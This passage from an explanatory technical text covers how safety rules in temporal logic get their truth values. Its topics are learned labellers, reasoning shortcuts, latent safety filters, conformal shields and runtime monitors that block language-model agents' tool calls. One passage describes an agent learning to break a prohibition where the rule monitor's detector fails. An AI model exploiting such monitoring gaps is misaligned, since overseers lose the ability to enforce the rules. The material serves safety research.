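Engineers may also be able to avoid labelling individual moments. In *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), the agent knows the automaton for its task but not what the symbols look like. It might know that it has to visit a pickaxe and a door without being able to recognise either. It learns to recognise them from the rewards it receives.

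The method makes both the labels and the automaton's state probabilistic:

1. A neural network looks at the observation at step t and gives each symbol σ a probability p_t(σ). The method assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step, so one of the symbols stands for "nothing here".
2. The probability of being in automaton state u′ is then q_t(u′) = Σ q_{t−1}(u) · p_t(σ), where the sum covers every pair of a state u and a symbol σ that leads from u to u′.
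3. Each automaton state has a known reward, so q_t gives a probability for each possible reward.
4. Training compares these predictions with the rewards the agent actually received and adjusts the network. Because every step is differentiable, an error in the predicted reward can be traced back to the labels at earlier steps.

Suppose the agent only has to reach the door, and the network gives the label *door* a probability of 0.3 for the current image. The predicted probability that the task is complete is then also 0.3. If the agent receives the final reward, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, and training raises the probability of *door* for images like this one. If it doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and training lowers that probability.

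Umili and colleagues alternate this with ordinary reinforcement learning, retraining the labeller every 120 episodes. They used a small grid world, which the agent observed either as coordinates or as images. Over 10,000 episodes, their agents earned nearly as much reward as agents given the true labels, especially when they observed coordinates. Agents with a recurrent network, which received the rewards but no automaton, generally did much worse.

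A single reward at the end of the task teaches the labeller little. If the task is to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, a failed run gives no information, and a successful one shows only that the last observation was one of the three. The researchers therefore gave partial rewards that increased as the automaton got closer to its goal.

This method still needs someone who knows what the symbols mean. Li and colleagues point out that such methods depend on a reward signal designed by hand. In a simulator, code that knows the true labels computes that signal. In a warehouse, a supervisor could mark whole runs as good or bad, which is less work than labelling every image, but would still have to notice when a robot's forks crossed the line.

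### Labels that fit the rewards but mean something else

The rewards may also fit more than one set of labels. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings that gives the right verdict on all the training data. Umili and colleagues define it as a function from symbols to symbols, other than the identity, that leaves the formula's output unchanged on every trace in the data. Some shortcuts, which they call unremovable, remain even if the data contain every possible trace.

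Take the formula F a ∧ F b and an alphabet of five symbols, a to e. Since α can send each symbol to any of the five, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings. A renaming leaves the output unchanged if it meets two conditions:

- It sends a and b to a and b in either order. If it sent both to a, a run that visited both places would look unfinished. This leaves 2 possibilities.
- It sends c, d and e to symbols other than a and b, since otherwise a run could appear to finish early. Each has 3 options, which makes 3³ = 27 possibilities.

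Together that gives 2 × 27 = 54 renamings, of which one is correct and 53 are shortcuts. This matches the number that Umili and colleagues found by computer. The same reasoning reproduces their counts for the other seven formulas and shows which symbols the rewards fail to distinguish:

| Formula | Renamings that fit, including the correct one | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F b | 54 | a and b can swap; c, d and e can be confused |
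| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 24 | a, b and c can trade places; d and e can be confused |
| F(a ∧ F b) | 27 | c, d and e can be confused |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 4 | d and e can be confused |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c | 8 | a and b can swap; d and e can be confused |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 8 | a and b can swap; c and d can be confused |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | 4 | d and e can be confused |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 4 | c and d can be confused |

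Umili and colleagues consider these numbers low, since even 54 is only 1.7% of all renamings. But that percentage is not the chance that training ends in a shortcut, because all 54 renamings predict the rewards equally well, so the rewards don't steer training toward the correct one. Every formula the researchers tested had at least three shortcuts.

A shortcut is harmless while the labeller is used only with the formula it was trained on, but it causes problems when engineers reuse the labeller with other formulas. For example, a robot might learn the propositions *bay* and *zone* from an inspection task, F bay ∧ F zone, with the labeller swapping the two.

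| Run | Formula | Verdict, true labels | Verdict, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| visits the bay, then the zone | F bay ∧ F zone | satisfied | satisfied |
| visits the bay, then the zone | F(bay ∧ F zone) | satisfied | violated |
| stays in the bay | G ¬zone | satisfied | violated |
| stays in the zone | G ¬zone | violated | satisfied |

The labeller performed perfectly on the inspection task, but its labels would let a robot that stayed in the zone all night pass a rule against entering it. Symbols that a formula never mentions are just as risky. Training on the alarm rule alone teaches a labeller nothing about *collision*, because the rule's verdict is the same whatever the robot hits.

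### Training on many formulas at once

More formulas leave fewer shortcuts, because a renaming has to fit all of them. For example, a and b can be swapped in F a ∧ F b but not in F(a ∧ F b). Pannacci and colleagues applied this idea by training one labeller and one policy together on 10,000 formulas. They found that the variety of tasks could replace the partial rewards, so the agent received a reward only when it completed or violated a formula.

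They compared their agent with one that had the true labels, in a grid world with randomly placed objects and in a continuous plane with coloured zones. Each cell gives the average return with learned labels, followed by the return with true labels:

| Environment and type of task | Formulas like those in training | Longer sequences | More sequences in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid, sequences only | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
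| grid, with something to avoid | 0.990 / 0.992 | 0.767 / 0.745 | 0.962 / 0.964 |
| plane, sequences only | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.930 / 0.983 |
| plane, with something to avoid | −0.008 / 0.002 | −0.207 / −0.175 | −0.185 / −0.152 |

An agent cannot violate a task that consists only of sequences, so in those rows the return equals the success rate. The largest gap there is about 5 percentage points. In the rows for tasks with something to avoid, each violation counts as −1, so the same return can come from different mixtures of success and failure.

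In the grid, the labeller's accuracy settled after about 5% of the training run. In the plane, its accuracy exceeded 95%, and it had most difficulty at the edges of the zones. In the last row, labelling was not the main obstacle, since the agent with true labels also failed. All the propositions in these tests concern the agent's own position, which is simpler to judge than whether a supervisor has given the all-clear.

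The labeller learned faster on tasks with something to avoid, because each violation brought an informative negative reward. For example, the negative reward for walking into lava helped the agent learn what lava looks like.

### When unsafe examples are rare or dangerous

A simulated agent can walk into lava as often as training requires. In the triangle-avoiding task of Li and colleagues, the random training trajectories had an average return of −0.84, so most of them broke the rule and the labeller's training data included many violations. A warehouse operator has very few recordings of robots hitting people and cannot stage collisions to get more.

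Nakamura and colleagues trained a safety filter, which is similar to a shield but learned, on an easily reproduced hazard, spilling sweets from an open bag. Their filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short numerical description z and predicts how z will change after each action. They recorded 1,300 trajectories of a robot arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which it lifted the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled sweets. They then labelled the images by hand and trained a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when a failure is visible.

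A spill that is already visible is too late to prevent, so the filter also computes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]},

where z′ is the predicted description after action a. V is negative if the robot has already failed or can no longer expect to avoid failing, so the states with positive V correspond to a shield's winning region. When V gets too low, a backup policy takes over. In a simulated run with the red blocks, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen, while V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

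The researchers tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, in 15 runs with the filter and 15 without. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4. All but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the sweets. A good policy spilled a single sweet in its 15 runs with or without the filter.

Their training method partly compensates for having few unsafe images. It averages the loss separately over safe and unsafe images, so if there are 99 safe images for every unsafe one, each unsafe image counts as much as 99 safe ones. This stops the classifier from scoring well by calling everything safe, but it can't add kinds of failure that are missing from the data. Having few unsafe images also makes testing harder. Even if a classifier caught all of 150 new unsafe examples, its miss rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

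The world model needs varied data too. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) considers a more dangerous gap, in which the training data never shows the robot entering the unsafe set. The filter then relies on predictions from a model that was not trained on the failures the filter has to prevent.

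It also matters where the safety labels enter the system. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs:

- a classifier trained on top of a finished world model
- a world model whose own training includes the safety labels
- a separate network, trained only on the safety labels, that runs beside the world model

If a trained world model has discarded the detail that separates a safe state from an unsafe one, no classifier built on it can recover that detail. Engineers can adjust the filter until it rarely accepts a failure, but it will then also reject the safe states it cannot distinguish from unsafe ones. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies hazards that the robot can only partly observe, and uses the second design so that training encourages the world model to retain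 what the labels depend on.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user define the unsafe condition with a single image while the robot is running. During training, the method treats any image in its data as a possible definition. Providing one image takes much less work than labelling a new dataset, but the image can be ambiguous. A photograph of a robot with its forks over the line could refer to the forks, the robot's position or something in the background.

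### When annotators disagree

Nakamura and colleagues labelled "apparent failures" by hand and did not measure how often two people would agree on a label. For a spill, people would probably disagree mostly about which image first shows a sweet leaving the bag. For *near_person* or *collision*, they may disagree about whether an event counts at all, as the FAA's reviewers might about near midair collisions.

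Rare labels can hide such disagreement. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 images as unsafe, and they agree on 10 of them:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| A: safe | 10 | 970 |

The two annotators agree on 98% of the images, but on only a third of the 30 images that at least one of them marked as unsafe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A classifier that matched annotator A exactly would miss half of the images that B considers unsafe.

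The remedy for a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If an annotator was tired or looked at a blurred image, more annotators and a majority vote will help. If A counts the forks as part of the robot and B does not, a vote only selects the more popular definition, and the company has to decide which one it wants. If the dispute can't be settled, the cautious choice again depends on the proposition's place in the formula. The engineers could label *collision* true if any annotator marks it, but label *cleared* true only if all of them do.

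### Giving the rule-setter its own sensors

So far the robot has mostly supplied its own labels. With a restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues proposed in 2019, whoever sets the rules supplies them. The agent has its own sensors and task. The bolt has separate sensors, a separate vocabulary, and formulas with rewards attached, and it runs an automaton for each formula. The agent receives the bolt's rewards on top of its own, and it can learn from its own observations and the automata's states without being given the meanings of the bolt's propositions.

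*Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital where a human guard works alongside a patrol robot. The guard knows which people have high security clearance and does not want the robot to stop them for checks, but the robot has no access to clearance records. The warehouse could similarly use ceiling cameras and a direct line to the alarm system, so that a fault in the robot's microphone would not affect the label *alarm*.

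The original proposal assumes that the bolt always has the correct truth values for its propositions. Verma and colleagues instead assign these values with classifiers, which may be wrong. A proposition counts as true if its score is at least 0.5, but the agent receives a small penalty whenever the automaton makes a transition based on a score between 0.5 and 0.9. This encourages the agent to comply in situations where the classifiers give high scores.

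In one test, an agent in a 6 × 6 grid had to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner on its way to a goal. The bolt recognised the top-right corner perfectly, but its score for the bottom-left corner never exceeded 0.87. Both routes earned the same reward for satisfying the rule, and the agent chose the top-right corner. The researchers concluded from their own inspection that the agents followed all four rules in the grid. In the Atari game *Breakout*, the agents failed to learn the task. The researchers' formula for visiting a corner "only once" allows several visits because it contains the same error as the red-light formula described earlier.

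The corner test rewards the agent for doing something. When the bolt enforces a prohibition instead, poor detection has the opposite effect. If the bolt must penalise the agent for entering a corner, but its score there stays below 0.5, the automaton never registers the visit and the agent receives no penalty. An agent that gains by cutting through that corner can then learn to break the rule where the bolt fails to detect it.

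## Calculating how labelling errors weaken a guarantee

To calculate the probability that a formula holds from the labeller's error rates, engineers have to work out how the controller responds to each wrong label. The formula may depend on hundreds of labels in a single run. Some wrong labels have no effect, but one at a bad moment can make the robot violate the formula. A labeller that is right 95% of the time therefore does not ensure that the formula holds in 95% of runs.

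### From a confusion matrix to a probability

Badithela and colleagues do this for their car, which must stop just before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is on it and must not stop there otherwise. They model the road as a row of 65 cells with the pavement beside cell 57, so the car should stop at cell 56, and a further rule forbids stopping any earlier. At every step, the perception software labels what is on the pavement as a pedestrian, an object or nothing, and the controller treats the label as correct.

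A confusion matrix gives the error rates. Each column shows, for one true class, how often the software reports each label:

| Reported label | True: pedestrian | True: object | True: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, which selects a column of the matrix.
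2. For each state of the car (its cell and speed) and each possible label, look up what the controller would do and which state would follow.
3. Give that move the probability of the label. If several labels lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.
4. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. A model checker, here a program called Storm, computes the probability that the formula holds from any starting state.

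The car's speed, measured in cells per step, can change by only one unit at a time. The controller slows the car to a speed of 1 when the label is "object", speeds up when it is "empty", and aims to stop in cell 56 when it is "pedestrian". Suppose there is a pedestrian on the pavement, and the car is travelling at speed 5 and has to brake now. The controller reduces the speed to 4 under either "pedestrian" or "object", so mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm at this point. These two labels have a combined probability of 12/15. With probability 3/15 the label is "empty", and the controller raises the speed to 6.

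One case is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 has 55 cells in which to stop, and 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55, so it has to slow down at every one of the next ten steps. In the first nine, either "pedestrian" or "object" will do. In the last, only "pedestrian" will, because the controller never goes below speed 1 for an object. The probability of stopping in the right place is therefore

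(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints this as 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The car stops for the pedestrian in about one approach in eleven, whereas the printed figure would mean about nine in ten.

A car with just enough room to stop succeeds with probability 0.27 from speed 5 and 0.67 from speed 1. Extra room helps because the car can make up for an early mistake. In the full results, the probability of stopping for a pedestrian generally fell as the initial speed or the speed limit rose.

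These figures cover only the moment of stopping. As written, the formula also forbids the car from driving on while the pedestrian is still there. If the car drew a fresh label at every step, it would eventually get "empty" while waiting, and if the controller then pulled away, the formula would hold with probability zero.

### Why neither recall nor precision is enough

Recall is the share of pedestrians that the software reports as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. Badithela and colleagues build a confusion matrix for each combination of precision p and recall r, assuming that the test set contains equal numbers of pedestrians, objects and empty pavements.

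If the speed limit is 1, the car can stop within a single step and only the last label matters. It then stops for a pedestrian with probability r, and passes an object without stopping with probability 1 − r(1/p − 1)/2. Three illustrative settings give:

| Precision | Recall | Stops for a pedestrian | Does not stop for an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
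| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Software that always reports a pedestrian has perfect recall, but the car stops at every empty pavement. If the software reports a pedestrian only in the clearest images, its precision can be almost perfect, but the car drives past most pedestrians. Moving the threshold for reporting a pedestrian makes the car better at following one rule and worse at following the other, and only a better classifier improves both. The paper's results for a speed limit of 5 show the same trade-off.

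Another drawback of precision is that it depends on how common pedestrians are. If only 1% of approaches in the middle row involved a pedestrian, precision would fall from 80% to about 7%, even though the car would behave the same way in each situation. Most pedestrian reports would then come from the many approaches without one.

Combining the two rules into a single probability is also misleading. If a pedestrian is present in 1% of approaches, the car in the middle row does the right thing about 90% of the time, while a car that never stops does so 99% of the time. Engineers therefore need to calculate and report the probability for each rule separately.

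### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The Markov chain draws each label from the matrix independently of earlier labels. But a real camera takes many nearly identical pictures of the same person, so whatever hides the person in one picture probably hides them in the next.

Suppose a detector misses people in 5% of frames, and the warehouse robot has ten frames to notice a worker. The table shows three detectors with that miss rate.

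| How the misses are distributed | Probability of missing a worker in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| independently in every frame | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 1% of workers in every frame, the rest independently in about 4% of frames | about 0.01 |
| 5% of workers in every frame, the rest never | 0.05 |

All three detectors have the same single-frame confusion matrix. In the middle row, almost all of the risk comes from a small group of people whom the detector always misses, such as those in dark overalls.

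Assuming that successive labels are independent makes a system look safer than it is when one correct label out of many is enough, and less safe than it is when every label has to be correct. The hand-checked example is the second kind, because the car needs a suitable label ten times in a row. If the label stayed the same throughout the approach, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", so the probability would be 0.67 instead of 0.089.

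Engineers can avoid the assumption by counting whole approaches instead of frames. If the detector detects the worker at least once in each of 300 separate approaches, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses the worker entirely in fewer than 1% of approaches. Confirming a miss rate of 10⁻¹³ this way would take about 30 trillion approaches.

Driving data suggest that misses persist. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor that uses the internal activity of a laser-scanner object detector to estimate whether the detector is missing something. The detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car in 15.25% of 6,019 test frames. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.686 using one frame and 0.704 using four. Another version scored 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses a second and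 a half later. Persistent errors may partly explain why those two scores are so close.

Yatbaz and colleagues note that failures often develop gradually, for instance as something moves in front of an object, but their evidence is indirect. The monitor is also too weak to solve the problem, because at a setting that catches 95% of frames with a miss, it raises an alarm in 76% of frames without one.

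### What agents learn from wrong labels

Persistent errors can do more damage when an agent trains with them, because it may learn behaviour that produces them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that receive the correct rewards during training but never the true labels while acting. Such an agent has to estimate which state its reward machine is in. They compared three methods:

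- The naive method takes the most likely labels at each step and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state, as Umili and colleagues do in their neural reward machines, and treats each step's labels as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network.

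In the simplest test, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it believes that a certain cell contains gold with probability 0.3. Digging there a second time is pointless, since every dig in that cell gives the same result. Independent updating nevertheless treats each dig as a new chance. After k digs, the robot's estimated probability of having gold is

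1 − 0.7ᵏ,

which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten, while the true probability is still 0.3. The same formula would be correct for digs in k different cells whose contents were independent.

In the second test, an agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and then returns home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the traffic light when it reverses through the intersection. In the third, a cleaning robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves a house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can find out only by entering the kitchen. The trained agents behaved as follows:

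| Test | Naive method | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | often digs in a cell with pyrite, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same place | digs in several cells |
| traffic light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside | enters and does the chores |

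The naive agent runs red lights because the light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label when reversing is "not red" and the agent's estimate never records a violation. It receives the real penalty only when it gets home. As Li, Chen and colleagues noted in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier version of this work, even the best possible labeller would not solve this, because the camera images do not contain the missing information. A lower threshold could help. If the software counted a crossing as a violation whenever the probability of red exceeded 0.1, reversing blindly would usually count as one.

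The kitchen robot with independent updating stays outside for the same reason that the mining robot keeps digging. After ten steps outside, it estimates the probability that a given chore has been done as 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98, so it has little reason to go in. The naive agent does better only by luck. Each chore is more likely undone than done, so the agent assumes that none has been done, and it goes into the kitchen because of this false belief.

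Li and colleagues also prove that independent updating can fail with any labeller when the agent cannot observe everything. In a warehouse version of their counterexample, the robot cannot tell after an alarm whether it is inside the zone, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the monitor's violated state. A moment later, it recognises a marker which shows that it was outside all along. The probability of a violation should now drop to zero, but the monitor has no transition out of the violated state, so the update can never reduce that probability. A method that estimates the monitor's state from the whole history can correct the mistake.

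Temporal dependency modelling came close to the performance of an agent with true labels in all the tests, but its training needs more information. Outside the gold test, the researchers collected 2,000 episodes per environment, between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps, and labelled them with the true propositions and the true machine states. Each estimator predicts the state of a particular machine, so a new rule needs a new estimator. Li and colleagues warn that there may be too little data about rare transitions, and for a rule against collisions, the rarest transition is the one into the violated state.

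An agent can sometimes learn to avoid unreliable labels. In a fourth test, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the labels were least certain near the distance at which a touch begins to count. All three methods produced successful policies, although only temporal dependency modelling estimated the machine's state well on random trajectories. Li and colleagues think the agents drove closer to the pillar, where the label was no longer in doubt.

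The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, as a labeller for the traffic-light test without further training. They gave it drawings of the grid and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. With either the naive method or independent updating, its labels predicted the machine's state nearly as well as those of a specially trained network. This was an easy recognition task, and the researchers did not train a policy with these labels. A better general-purpose labeller also would not fix how either method combines labels over time.

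### Learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels

Li and colleagues gave their agents a correct reward machine. Parac and colleagues drop that assumption in work from late 2026, in which the agent has to learn the machine from noisy labels as well. Their method, Prob-IRM, first converts each sensor reading into a probability using Bayes' rule:

P(event | sensor fires) = a·π / (a·π + (1 − b)(1 − π)).

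Here π is how often the event occurs, a is the probability that the sensor fires when the event occurs, and b is the probability that it stays silent when the event doesn't. In a simulated office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, a sensor with a = b = 0.99 fires, and the probability that coffee is present is only 0.65. The probability is much lower for rarer events. If the warehouse robot collides at one step in 100,000, an equally accurate collision sensor would be right about once in every thousand times it fired.

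The method then works in a loop:

1. It draws ten ordinary traces at random from the label probabilities of each episode.
2. A logic-learning program looks for a simple machine that classifies most of these traces correctly. It may write some off as noise if explaining them would make the machine too complicated.
3. The agent trains on this machine, using independent updating to estimate its state.
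4. If the machine's estimates disagree too much with how the episodes really ended, the program learns a new machine.

The fourth step requires someone or something to know for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or was unfinished.

Parac and colleagues tested the method on three office tasks and three tasks with moving coloured balls. They used perfect sensors and sensors whose detections were right 90% or 80% of the time, with noise only on the events needed first. The agents took longer to train than agents given a correct handwritten machine but generally did about as well, except on the hardest office task at 80%. An older method that treated every label as correct mostly worked with perfect sensors but did worse with noisy ones.

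With 80% sensors, performance was high on tasks that involved visiting up to three locations in sequence, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each visit has a 0.8 probability of appearing in a sampled trace, all five appear in only about a third of the traces, and false detections spoil some of those.

In one test with noise on every sensor, the learned machine outperformed the correct one. In the correct machine, small probabilities of false detections accumulated until the software marked the task as finished and ended the episode early. They accumulated more slowly in the learned machine. An engineer choosing between the two on performance alone would have picked the wrong specification.

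Like the digging robot, the method treats repeated readings as new evidence. If a robot stays in one cell and gets the same reading three times, its belief that it has found coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96 without any new information. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this but saw little effect in their experiments. When they replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, performance was suboptimal with both the learned and the handwritten machines. Repeated errors may have contributed, since a fixed classifier makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, but some of these classifiers were also inaccurate to begin with.

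### Shields for several possible states

Instead of calculating the effect of wrong labels afterwards, engineers can make the robot act more cautiously when its perception is uncertain. The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues replaces the single estimated state with a set of possible states, using a technique called conformal prediction. A simple version for 95% coverage works as follows:

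1. Take calibration images that played no part in training, and record the probability that the network gives to the true state in each.
2. Set a cut-off that about 95% of these probabilities reach. With 99 calibration images, it is the fifth-lowest probability.
3. For a new image, include every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.

The resulting set contains the true state with at least 95% probability, provided the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network will produce large sets. The shield then allows an action only if an ordinary probabilistic shield would allow it in every state in the set.

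In the corridor from the section on shields, suppose the robot cannot tell whether it is in cell 1 or cell 2, but does know the monitor's state:

| Monitor state | Allowed in cell 1 | Allowed in cell 2 | Allowed for the set {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | in, stay, out | stay, out | stay, out |
| warned | stay, out | out | out |
| restricted | out | nothing | nothing |

In the last row the robot gets stuck, as it did earlier when it could not tell cell 0 from cell 1. This time, moving out is the best action in both cells, but the shield blocks it because no action in cell 2 is safe enough.

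Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. They divided its distance from the line into five ranges and its heading into three, which gave 15 states. They placed the robot at random positions, took 5,500 camera images, and used 15% for calibration and another 15% for testing. They used the test images to build a confusion matrix showing how often each true state led to each set of estimated states. A model checker then calculated the probability of failing, getting stuck or finishing successfully in runs of up to 30 steps.

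The experiments compared conformal shields at coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% with an ordinary shield that relied on a single estimate. The conformal shields generally led to fewer failures, and higher coverage reduced them further. But it also made the prediction sets larger, so the robot more often got stuck with no allowed action. This never happened with the ordinary shield, which allowed at least one action in every state. At 95% coverage, the conformal shield could also produce more successful runs than the ordinary shield. At the higher levels, the robot was very likely to get stuck and succeeded less often than with the ordinary shield. Some of the reduction in failures therefore came from runs that ended before the robot could leave the taxiway.

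These results also depend on frames being independent, since the model draws a new set from the confusion matrix at every step. The test set had only 825 images, about 55 per state. If a mistake never appeared in the images for a state, the model gave it a probability of zero, although its true rate could be as high as 5%.

### Why the shield's guarantee remains unproved

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, any action the shield allows has a risk of at most λ. Here 1 − α is the coverage, and λ is the ordinary shield's risk threshold. Even this guarantee would have been modest, because the risk calculation assumes perfect perception after the current step.

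They could not prove it because the proof would need calibration images from the states that the shielded robot visits, in the same proportions. In their formal description, the first calibration data instead come from a robot that acts at random without a shield.

Overall coverage depends on the proportion of images taken in each region. Suppose the sets contain the true state for 99% of images taken near the centre line and 79% of those taken near the edge. If 80% of the calibration images come from the centre, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 95%. A robot that spends half its time near the edge gets coverage of only 89%. Even when overall coverage is 95%, it is only 79% near the edge, where mistakes are most dangerous.

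Collecting new calibration data with the shield switched on may not solve the problem, because recalibrating changes the sets, which changes the allowed actions and therefore the states the robot visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Their bound on the risk of a whole run does not help either, since it requires perfect perception.

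If the coverage did hold at every step, the probability that at least one set in a run omits the true state would be at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, even if the steps were not independent. Over 30 steps, this gives a rough upper bound of 0.15 for 99.5% coverage. For 95% coverage the sum is 1.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

### True labels for the test set

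Every calculation in this section compares the system's output with a record of what was true. Badithela and colleagues need the true class of each test image. Li and colleagues need true machine states to train their best method, and Parac and colleagues need to know how each episode ended. Scarbro and colleagues read the robot's exact position from the simulator. In a warehouse, people or better sensors would have to supply this record, and it could contain errors. If annotators mislabel 2% of the test images, engineers can't tell from an apparent error rate of 2% whether the errors came from the labeller, the annotators or both.

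Someone also has to fix the definition before anyone can label the test set. Suppose the warehouse tests its *zone* detector on 1,000 images. In 100 of them, the centre of the robot's base is over the line, and in another 40, only the forks are. The detector reports *zone* in only the first 100. Under L₁, which considers only the centre of the base, its miss rate is zero. Under L₂, which counts any part of the robot, it misses 40 of 140 cases, or 29%. An engineer who put the L₁ figure into a Markov chain could correctly calculate that labelling errors never cause a violation. But the robot could still park with its forks over the line during an alarm, which a safety officer using L₂ would count as a violation.

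## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model selects actions and carries them out by calling software tools. A customer-service agent, for example, may look up an order, check the customer's identity and issue a refund. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, so a log of calls is a sequence of discrete steps. The log is stored in computer memory, like the program variables that Pnueli wrote about, which suggests that labelling should be much easier here than in a warehouse.

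### Checking a refund rule before each call

Suppose an online shop has the rule "no refund before identity is verified". In LTL this is

¬refund W verified.

The proposition *refund* is true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* is true at a step where the identity check returns a match. The rule uses the operator W because many customers never ask for a refund and so never need an identity check.

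Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use nearly the same rule as an example, with a policy check in place of the identity check. Their system, ContrAgent, handles each call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs and works out which propositions the call would make true.
2. It adds the call to the trace provisionally and updates the outstanding requirement by formula progression, as in the monitor for the alarm rule.
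3. If the requirement becomes false, the tool does not run. The software removes the call from the trace and tells the agent what to do first.
4. Otherwise the tool runs, and its result settles any propositions that depend on it.

Here is the refund rule applied to an invented conversation:

| Proposed call | Labels | Requirement after the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order 8841 | {} | ¬refund W verified | run |
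| refund order 8841 | {refund} | false | block |
| verify customer 17 (result: no match) | {} | ¬refund W verified | run |
| verify customer 17 (result: match) | {verified} | true | run |
| refund order 8841 | {refund} | true | run |

If the blocked refund stayed in the trace, the run would count as a violation although no money had moved.

A robot's shield has to look ahead because the robot may be unable to stop in time. Checking the next call is enough for the refund rule, since the agent can always choose not to issue a refund.

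Blocking cannot enforce a duty such as G(refund → F confirmed), which requires a confirmation after every refund. But an agent's session is finite, so engineers can use LTLf and check for unfinished duties when it ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unfinished duties. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that follow company manuals, refuses the call that would end the task until the agent has done its duties or reached a limit on the number of calls.

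The refund rule also wrongly allows the agent to verify customer 17 and then refund an order that belongs to customer 23. To prevent this, the shop needs a separate copy of the rule for each customer c, ¬refund(c) W verified(c). Anand and colleagues do this for travel bookings, where an agent must check the distance before it books, so a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses first-order logic for its rules, which can compare the arguments of different calls. One of its airline rules allows a cancellation only if the agent has already checked the same reservation for flights already flown and found none.

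### Events, database facts and judgements

The copy for each customer needs more information than the original rule. A refund call may contain only an order number, so the monitor has to find out who owns the order. Propositions about agents get their truth values in three main ways:

| Kind | Example | What decides it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| event | the agent called the refund tool with an amount above $50 | the log of calls | the action happens outside the log or in a form the software does not recognise |
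| database fact | order 8841 belongs to customer 17 | a query | the record is wrong or out of date |
| judgement | the customer consented; this message reveals confidential data | a classifier, another language model or a person | the judge misreads the text, or people disagree about what counts |

The perception problem that robots face largely disappears when rules refer to events. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a rule. Their rules detected 75.1% of these runs. Detection rose only to 75.4% when they gave the most influential proposition, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, its true value. They attribute the remaining quarter to violations that their rules did not cover, though the test corrected only one proposition.

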